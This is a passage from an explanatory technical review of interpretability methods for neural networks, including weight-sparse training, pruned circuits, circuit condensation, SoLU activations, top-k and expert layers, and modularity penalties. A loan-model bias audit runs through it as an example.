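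They tested bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed one channel that represents the type of quotation mark, translated the change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with the other kind of mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These cases show that some sparse channels have counterparts in the dense model, though much of the dense model's computation may still have no counterpart in the sparse one. If bridges worked on a larger scale, the bank could keep its dense model, with every decision unchanged, and study a sparse model alongside it.

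### Pruned circuits that misdescribe the model

An auditor needs a circuit to be faithful, meaning it matches what the full model does internally. In February 2026 a researcher replicated the work with models trained on short English stories and found that pruning can produce small, readable circuits that are not faithful. The replication mostly confirmed the main comparison. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some of them did on a third.

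In one of these tasks, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which make no sense in that position. After the same model was pruned again, a circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy.

The model had never learned this task, so the search for masks must have created the behaviour. Many nodes in a large network have effects that cancel one another, and a search can produce outputs that the full network never gives by choosing which nodes to remove. The final normalisation step makes this easier because pruning shrinks the residual stream and normalisation scales it back up, which magnifies any small contribution that remains. When the researcher held the scaling at the full model's values,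 circuits with the same loss were much larger.

Some nodes also changed roles. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In one circuit, an attention head that focused on the person's name in the full model attended equally to every word after pruning.

Circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. In one task, each prompt named two people, and the correct pronoun matched the first. Every prompt used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The researcher pruned one model 100 times from different random masks, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full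 model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. The loan model's auditor could run into the same problem if every applicant from a minority district in the sample also had a low income, because a pruned circuit might then use only income even though the model relied on the postcode.

The researcher pointed out that these results show a problem with the pruning method and don't show whether sparse training itself is promising. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with averages, but the replication mostly set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and the researcher later suspected that those larger circuits were more faithful.

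### Descriptions of single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) give evidence that doesn't depend on pruning. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

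To score a rule, they measured the loss with the weight kept only where the rule holds, and again with it kept only where the rule doesn't hold. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule holds reduces that increase to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places reduces the increase to 0.0009, those places account for 10%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would account for the whole effect without describing anything.

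The best rule for each weight was chosen on one sample of text and tested on others. The strictest test used ten new samples, and a weight counted only if its average score passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
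| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from the replication. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description of their use. The strictest test gives lower rates but a clearer contrast. The two story models have the same architecture, but the sparse one's rate is about twice the other's on a single sample and more than six times the other's on ten. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifts the rates by up to 30 percentage points but does not change the order of the four models.

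These results support sparse training itself, because nobody searched for a set of nodes that would give particular answers. They are limited, though, because a rule identifies the inputs on which a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Most of the rules list tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. In a sparse loan model, an auditor might quickly find the weights that matter for postcodes, but would need other tests to learn whether those weights raise or lower an applicant's score.

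### Rewriting a finished model's weights

Rewriting an existing model's weights is a more direct way to understand it than training a new model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix W with a product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zeros. Each number passed from A to B becomes a unit that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. They choose A and B so that the product has nearly the same effect as W on activations the model actually produces.

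If AB equalled W exactly, replacing W with AB would move the computation without changing it. Exact products are easy to find, but their factors are usually dense. Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of exact product on one matrix in the language model GPT-2. The circuits in both needed more edges than those in the sparse, approximate version, which slightly changes the model's function.

The errors add up when many matrices change together. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries on ordinary text reduced it to 3.44. A model that they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached about the same loss (3.45) but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 20.6 million for the rewritten model. However, the extra training taught the rewritten model to predict text,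 not to match the original GPT-2, so it could restore the average loss without restoring the original function.

Yan and colleagues also found that removing the circuit from the model trained sparse from the start had little effect on two of four tasks, whereas circuits in the rewritten model remained necessary on all four. This is another reason for caution about pruned circuits, though it may not apply to Gao and colleagues' models, because the model trained sparse in this comparison kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations.

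### Sparse attention through further training

Other methods retrain a finished model with a penalty on its connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, penalise attention edges, the links through which a head carries information from one token to another. Ordinary attention gives every available link a weight above zero, so some information can pass even through the weakest. They therefore add a gate to each link that is either 0 or 1. During training the gates are random, and the probability that a gate is open depends on the two tokens it connects. The training procedure minimises

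expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

where τ is the highest acceptable loss. Here λ multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, and the procedure adjusts it automatically. When the loss is above τ, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training closes more gates. An additional term keeps the output probabilities close to the original model's.

GPT-2 had an original loss of 3.48 and a target loss, τ, of 3.50. OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, had an original loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29. These targets allowed perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, with 0.22% of attention edges active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo.

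Draye and colleagues then looked for the fewest components that account for 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. In the sparse models, these circuits had 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. For the task of copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. Part of the reduction in edges follows directly from the training, since a model with under 1% of its edges has few left to include in a circuit. The reduction in heads is more informative because the penalty doesn't apply to the number of heads.

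The method comes closer to relocation than training from scratch does, because it starts from the original model and includes a term for matching that model's outputs. But the firm limit applies only to the average loss. If the bank used the method on its loan model, the average loss could stay below τ while decisions became worse for a small group of applicants and slightly better for everyone else.

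### Circuit Condensation

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) concentrates one chosen behaviour into a smaller circuit. Training keeps the original weights fixed and changes only a low-rank adapter, a set of small corrections to the model's matrices. The adapter has about 1 to 2% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights.

The method treats the model as a graph in which each attention head and each MLP is one component, and an edge runs from every component to each later one that can receive its output. GPT-2's graph has 2,041 edges, and Qwen3-4B's, the largest in the study, has 43,993. Each test prompt has a corrupted version with the same form but a different correct answer. An open edge carries the activation from the real prompt, while a closed edge carries the activation from the corrupted one, which is still a plausible signal but lacks the information needed for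 the right answer.

Senthil Kumar states the goal as an optimisation problem over both the edges and the adapter:

minimise the number of open edges, subject to

- accuracy on the task ≥ accuracy with every edge open − 0.05
- perplexity on other text ≤ 1.05 × the original model's perplexity

There are far too many combinations of edges to try them all, so the procedure works in rounds:

1. It ranks the open edges by a gradient-based estimate of how much closing each one would affect the answer.
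2. It closes the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. It "heals" the model by training the adapter for up to 500 steps, with those edges closed, to match the original model's output probabilities.
4. It checks the result on new examples. The accuracy limit applies both to the circuit and to the adapted model with every edge open, and the perplexity limit applies to the adapted model. If the result passes, the next round starts from the smaller circuit. If not, the procedure restores the previous state and tries a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

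The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities because training on correct answers could let it relearn the task through the remaining edges. The limits are hard because performance can hold steady for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. Under a soft penalty, the reduction in edges might outweigh that collapse.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models, repeating each of the 32 settings three times, and compared the condensed circuits with those that the strongest published search method found in the unchanged models. The condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of the 32 settings, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. How much smaller they were depended heavily on the behaviour.

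| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges | Original model's accuracy | Condensed circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated word pair | 18.2-fold | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence about two people | 17.7-fold | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 5.1-fold | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 2.7-fold | 100% | 99.4% |

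A control with frozen weights used the same ranking, cuts and limits but never trained an adapter, which separates the effect of training from that of the search. Its circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Healing without closing any edges left the behaviour's influence spread over about as many edges as before. Training with edges closed therefore seems to have moved the computation. After condensation, the chosen behaviour became 2 to 16 times easier to locate, depending on the task, while the other three typically didn't change.

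Smaller circuits allow checks that are impractical on larger ones. In 19 runs the circuit had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset, and in 11 of those runs no smaller subset was sufficient. On the recipient task, closing all of a circuit's edges reduced accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to guessing, while closing the same number of random edges left it at 98%.

The number of edges, however, doesn't measure computation inside a component, and an entire MLP counts as one component. In the models that Senthil Kumar examined in detail, the adapter's largest individual corrections were in MLP matrices, so some of the complexity may have moved inside the components. The adapter can't perform the tasks alone, since accuracy falls to chance or below when every edge is closed.

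### How close condensation comes to relocation

On the chosen behaviours, condensation comes fairly close to moving the computation without changing it. In the median run, the condensed circuit selected the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. The median KL divergence was 0.215, which means that the circuit's probability for a token the original model produces is lower by a factor of about 1.24 on average.

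Those figures describe the circuit with all other edges closed. In practice, a developer would run the adapted model with every edge open, and that model's outputs changed more noticeably on other text. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 9% higher than the original's in the median setting and about 70% higher in the worst. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The procedure's 5% limit on perplexity didn't prevent this because it was checked on a different mixture of text. More than half of the settings would have exceeded the limit on WikiText-2. Condensation therefore mostly moves the computation behind the chosen behaviour, but as a side effect it changes what the model does elsewhere.

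The condensed circuit may also differ from the original mechanism. Nearly all of its edges already ranked highly in the original model, but as Senthil Kumar notes, the same edges can carry a different computation once the weights have changed. The recipient task in GPT-2 allows a check, because earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that perform it and described their roles. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them from that list, while an equally accurate circuit in the unchanged model had 61, including 25 from the list. When Senthil Kumar altered one step of the published mechanism, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original model. The condensed circuit therefore seems to follow the published account more closely than GPT-2 itself does, though the difference in size may explain part of the gap.

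The published mechanism in GPT-2 includes eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the primary heads stop working, and condensation dropped three of them. This could mislead a bank that condensed the loan model's use of postcodes and then removed the resulting circuit from the original model, because a backup path might still lower the scores of applicants from minority districts. If the bank instead used the condensed model, the circuit would describe the model that makes the decisions, but the bank would have to repeat its tests on all kinds of applications, because the retraining could have changed decisions unrelated to postcodes.

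## Penalties and activation functions that favour few active neurons

A network with few connections can still have thousands of neurons active at once. Developers can also train a network so that only a few neurons respond to any one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this "feature-sparse" training, along with weight-sparse and attention-sparse training, as a way to build models that people can interpret. If an application activated 20 of the loan model's neurons instead of 5,000, the auditor would have far fewer to explain, and each might represent a single property of the applicant.

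### Why sparse activity should help, and why superposition resists it

The usual penalty on activations is L1, the sum of their absolute values. It favours giving each feature its own neuron. For example, a feature with a direction of length 1 can activate one neuron at 1 or four neurons at 0.5 each. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, but the L1 penalty is 1 with one neuron and 2 with four. Spreading the feature evenly over 100 neurons raises the penalty to 10.

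Superposition makes this layout hard to achieve, because there may be too few neurons for all the features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The rarer the features were, the more of them a network stored. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

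Neurons that compute something behave similarly. In another experiment, 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were common, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature appeared in only 1 input in 1,000. Language has many features rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens, and a separate neuron for each person would require a much larger model.

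Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from the toy models but raised their loss. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as deleting features whose importance falls below a threshold. Deleting features changes what the network computes, and it would affect rare cases first. A loan model trained this way might lose its feature for seasonal work and misjudge the few applicants who depend on such work.

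The toy networks use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. Most networks don't, so training can lower an L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the outgoing weights, without making the network sparser. Developers can prevent this by also penalising the weights, or by limiting how many neurons are active instead of how strongly they respond.

### When pressure for sparsity reduces sharing

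If a layer has enough neurons, features may not need to share them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features from 64 input numbers, with about eight features present at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one by one. With 1,024 neurons, changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) greatly changed the number of monosemantic neurons but left the loss the same. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron.

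The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron's output at zero until its input passes a threshold, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active, and let them rise slowly until the neurons became active. This method produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with little or no increase in loss.

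An L1 penalty on activations worked about as well at the best strength found. A stronger penalty harmed task performance, and a weaker one left more neurons shared between features. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, but a slightly lower loss when there were more neurons than the 512 features. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 shared neurons. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained once a typical input contained twice as many features as there were input dimensions.

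### When pressure for sparsity causes sharing

An L1 penalty can also lead features to share a neuron when the task doesn't require it. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues found this in networks with at least as many neurons as features. They call it incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random initial weights.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report of the work, explains the mechanism. At first, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. The task loss increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. If, over some period, the task loss adds 10% of a weight's size and the penalty subtracts 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows by 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks by 0.005. The break-even weight, here 0.1, rises during training until each feature has only one neuron left, usually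 the one with the largest weight at the start.

Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output step sets negative values to zero, so the features don't interfere and both keep the neuron.

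With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of the pairs that do have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to prevent sharing, which disappears only when the number of neurons approaches n².

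A reader objected that these networks never received two features at once. If both features of a shared neuron were present, their effects would cancel and the network would miss both, so training on such inputs should discourage sharing. One of the researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They added that without the L1 penalty, every neuron would respond to every feature, since nothing would favour one set of directions over another. The penalty therefore makes most neurons in this model easier to interpret, but some still respond to two features. An auditor who finds that a neuron is positive for minority districts would also need to check what makes it negative.

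### The softmax linear unit

Instead of adding a penalty, developers can change the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this in the MLP layers of transformers. The standard function there was GeLU, which acts on each neuron separately and is close to x multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. They replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

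SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Let x be the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax converts x into positive shares that add up to 1. Neuron i's share is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons, and its input is multiplied by that share. Large inputs get most of the total, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size.

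SoLU seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed only as well as standard models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. One would expect this loss if superposition had been improving performance. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm step directly after SoLU, originally because they thought it might fix problems with the scale of the activations. Performance recovered almost completely. At every size up to 50 billion weights, the new models matched standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large.

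To test whether the neurons were still interpretable, three of the researchers rated 600 of them without knowing which model each came from. For each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they drew 60 neurons at random from a standard model and 60 from a model with SoLU and LayerNorm. A rater spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase about music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

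In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 interpretable neurons to 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain was smaller. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes, or that something about training deep models weakens the effect.

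They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. This model's share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two, so SoLU may account for only part of the improvement. Still, SoLU helped them interpret layers they had barely understood before, especially the first MLP layer. In the early layers they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and in the middle layers they found a neuron that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

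### How LayerNorm restores suppressed features

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list from every entry and then divides by the standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / sd(v)

Multiplying v by a positive number c multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by c, so LN(cv) = LN(v). Softmax divides every exp(xᵢ) by the same positive sum, which we can call Z. SoLU(x) is therefore x · exp(x) multiplied by 1/Z, and LayerNorm removes that factor:

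LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Dividing by Z shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but it has no effect on anything after the LayerNorm. A model trained with x · exp(x) instead of SoLU would therefore compute the same outputs. Only the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm would differ, and those are the activations the raters examined.

The table shows the effect in a layer with four neurons for a feature with its own neuron, a feature spread over all four, and the two features together.

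| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Own neuron: (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread out: (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both: (5, 1, −1, −1) | (4.89, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the largest activation of the spread-out feature is about a ninth of the other feature's, so someone looking for strong activations would probably miss it. LayerNorm then restores its exact original values. In the first two rows, the lists have the same overall length after LayerNorm, so later layers receive each feature at full strength. But when the features occur together, the spread-out one almost vanishes and LayerNorm doesn't restore it.

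Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Features in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Features in the second tier remain as small activations and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active.

To check this, one researcher studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples, taken from before and after the LayerNorm, by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, examples from after the LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which side of the LayerNorm each example came from, but the difference was striking and matched the two-tier account's prediction.

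This effectively hides features, although nobody had penalised the model for having detectable ones. If the loan model used SoLU and LayerNorm, its estimate of ethnicity could be spread over many neurons, look negligible in the activations the auditor reads, and still lower an applicant's score. Elhage and colleagues warned that such features could make people wrongly believe they understood the whole model. They still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them read many features they could not read before.

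### Doubts about rating neurons by their strongest activations

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the study saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method, which looks only at a neuron's strongest activations. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning when it responds strongly would usually have a single meaning at weaker levels too. Later experiments made this seem less likely, particularly when developers try to make the strongest activations readable. They concluded that the method is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning.

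The measure can mislead. In some of the toy models, a neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so its strongest activations all came from the main feature while its weaker ones had many causes. SoLU makes this problem worse because it shrinks weak activations, and LayerNorm can then scale them back up. The difference between 35% and 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU changed what the strongest activations look like, but weak evidence that it reduced superposition. One rater, who was less willing than the others to ignore small activations, found only about 20% of the standard models' neurons interpretable, compared with about 60% for SoLU. A stricter standard might thus have shown a larger benefit, though this is one person's judgement.

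### Keeping only the largest activations

Top-k activation functions keep only the k largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero, applying inside the model itself a rule that some sparse autoencoders use. A network can't get around this rule by shrinking all its activations, because the rule depends on their order, not their size. A later normalisation step can't restore the activations that were set to zero.

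*TopK Language Models* (2025) builds this function into chosen layers of a transformer, so those layers' activations are equivalent to the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders after the model is finished. If an autoencoder fails to find a concept, they can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it. Building sparsity into the model avoids this uncertainty and keeps neurons comparable across stages of training. The study reports that these models are about as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, and that changing individual neurons can steer their output.

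*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested readability with a stricter method than the SoLU raters used. A language model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, based on the text that activated the neuron most. Using only the description, it then sorted 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss. The dense model therefore scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test partly addresses the doubts about strong activations, because it included inactive examples and some weaker activations, though it still favoured strong ones.

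Some developers want sparse activity for speed rather than readability. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applied an L1 penalty to MLP activations and found that activity settled at a low level after about 1,000 training steps. Some neurons stopped responding, but at the recommended penalty strength this did not evidently harm the models' performance on other tasks.

### Spending computation only on active neurons

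Elhage and colleagues also considered how models might avoid superposition without performing worse. In an ordinary MLP, an inactive neuron takes as much computation as an active one, so using each neuron for several rare features saves computation. If a model computed only its active neurons, it could have many more neurons, and sharing them between features would save much less. They therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks called experts and run only a few for each token.

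Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron. For every token, a small gating network scores all the neurons and selects the eight with the highest scores. Each selected neuron measures the MLP's input z along one direction and writes the result along another:

output = sum over the selected neurons of gᵢ × (inᵢ · z) × outᵢ

where gᵢ is the neuron's score, and inᵢ and outᵢ are the directions it reads from and writes to. The full layer runs several such selections in parallel. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the MLP weights.

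Schug compared designs trained with the same amount of computation, at four different computation budgets. The new models predicted text at least competitively with dense and mixture-of-experts models at each budget. Adding a conventional activation function made them worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. In these experiments, very sparse activity did not reduce performance as SoLU alone had done. Even the largest budget was far smaller than those used for commercial models, so it's unclear whether the result would hold for them.

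Without an activation function, the MLP's computation for a token is linear once the gating network has selected the neurons, and the selected neurons and their scores fully describe that computation. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug searched for tokens with similar selections. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for a character's name included other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were fairly distant and had no obvious connection. These results are evidence that groups of neurons have recognisable roles, but they do not show that each neuron has a single meaning. An auditor would also have to explain the gating network's choices, since a loan model could use the postcode to choose the neurons that process an application.

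### Training a model alongside sparse autoencoders

Another approach leaves the model's neurons dense but trains the model so that sparse autoencoders can describe it better. In one small experiment, a researcher trained a four-layer model on Shakespeare's works, one character at a time, with sparse autoencoders before and after every transformer block. The total loss was

prediction loss + average over autoencoders of (λ × reconstruction error ÷ size of activations + sparsity penalty)

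The reconstruction error is the difference between the model's activations and the autoencoder's version of them. Dividing it by the size of the activations prevents the model from reducing the error just by shrinking them. This shrinking is another form of the rescaling that can defeat an L1 penalty.

A model trained with an autoencoder might become easier for that autoencoder to describe without becoming easier to interpret in general. The researcher therefore discarded the original autoencoders and trained new ones on the finished model. With about 50 active entries, the new autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better than autoencoders trained on an ordinary model preserved that model's predictions. The improvement was reliable at most layers but not at the third.

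The model's own prediction loss was slightly lower than without the penalty. This may be because the penalty reduced overfitting to a small dataset, which would not help a large model that sees each text only once. The researcher acknowledged that a model could improve these scores by combining several features into each entry, which would make it less readable, but found no sign of this. Training the autoencoders throughout adds a lot of computation, and the researcher did not test whether the approach works on a large model.

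### Ordinary neurons may already be sparse enough

Recent work suggests that ordinary neurons are a better starting point for interpreting a model than many researchers believed, although all of these methods are based on the assumption that they are a poor one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the usual tests for autoencoder entries to the activations inside ordinary MLPs and found only a small gap in interpretability between the two.

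In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained without any of the methods described above. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They replaced neurons outside a proposed circuit with their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They then replaced the neurons inside the circuit instead and checked that the preference disappeared.

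About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of entries needed from sparse autoencoders. Two changes from earlier work explain this. First, Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together, and circuits there were about 100 times larger. Second, Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on the answer more accurately.

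This approach has an advantage for oversight because it describes the model people already use. It requires no retraining, which could alter the model's decisions, and it avoids the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders. It also weakens the case for accepting a large loss in performance to make neurons sparse. But finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning, since the same neurons may do something else on other inputs. The auditor could use this method to trace how the postcode affects the existing loan model's decisions, but would need further tests before removing the neurons involved, since some of them might also help to assess income or credit history.

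## Penalties for modular structure and methods that choose where learning happens

Removing the neurons that use the postcode would be safer if they formed a group of their own. A network has structural modularity if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. It has functional modularity if each group does one job. Developers can encourage structural modularity with a penalty on weights, but the resulting groups don't always do separate jobs.

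### How well a network divides into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. For any division of the neurons into groups, they calculate the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group ÷ total link strength of the group's neurons)

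Suppose the loan model's neurons form two groups, and the links have a total strength of 9 inside each group and 2 between the groups. A link inside a group counts twice, once for each neuron it touches, so each group's total is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the totals were 5 inside each group and 10 between the groups, the n-cut would be 1. A network with a low n-cut is called highly clusterable, meaning that the links between its groups are weak compared with the links inside them.

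A few strong weights among many weak ones can lower the n-cut by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and check whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. By this test, dropout made fully connected image classifiers more clusterable. L1 and L2 penalties often lowered the n-cut itself but made the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. Learning seems to matter too, since *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that networks trained on random data they could not learn were no more clusterable, after pruning, than random networks with the same weights.

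To train for a low n-cut, Filan and colleagues needed a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Let A be the matrix of link strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The matrix D⁻¹(D − A) has one eigenvalue of zero for each part of the network with no links to the rest. If its k-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the network almost separates into k parts. Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues, after normalising the weights so that the measure stayed meaningful. They trained ten small digit classifiers with the penalty and ten without, and measured each one before and after pruning 90% of its weights.

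| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but the table only partly supports this. Without pruning, shuffled copies of the penalised networks divided into clusters more cleanly than the networks did, so the penalty seems to have changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement improved, but accuracy was almost four percentage points lower than without the penalty.

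A method that requires less computation acts only at the start of training. Filan and colleagues gave each neuron one of ten tags and reduced the initial strength of links between neurons with different tags. Fully connected networks became more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but the method worked much less well on convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

### Penalising the length of connections

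The usual penalties don't depend on the order of the neurons in a layer, so they give neurons that work together no reason to be neighbours. In a brain, by contrast, a long connection takes up space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this with brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position and makes long connections expensive:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum over connections of length × |weight|)

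length = A × (sideways distance between the two neurons) + y

Here y is the distance between layers, and A sets how much sideways distance counts. A similar but smaller term penalises the biases. If A is zero, the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 between neurons that are 0.8 of a layer's width apart has a penalty of 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85. The same weight between neurons in line with each other has a penalty of 0.05.

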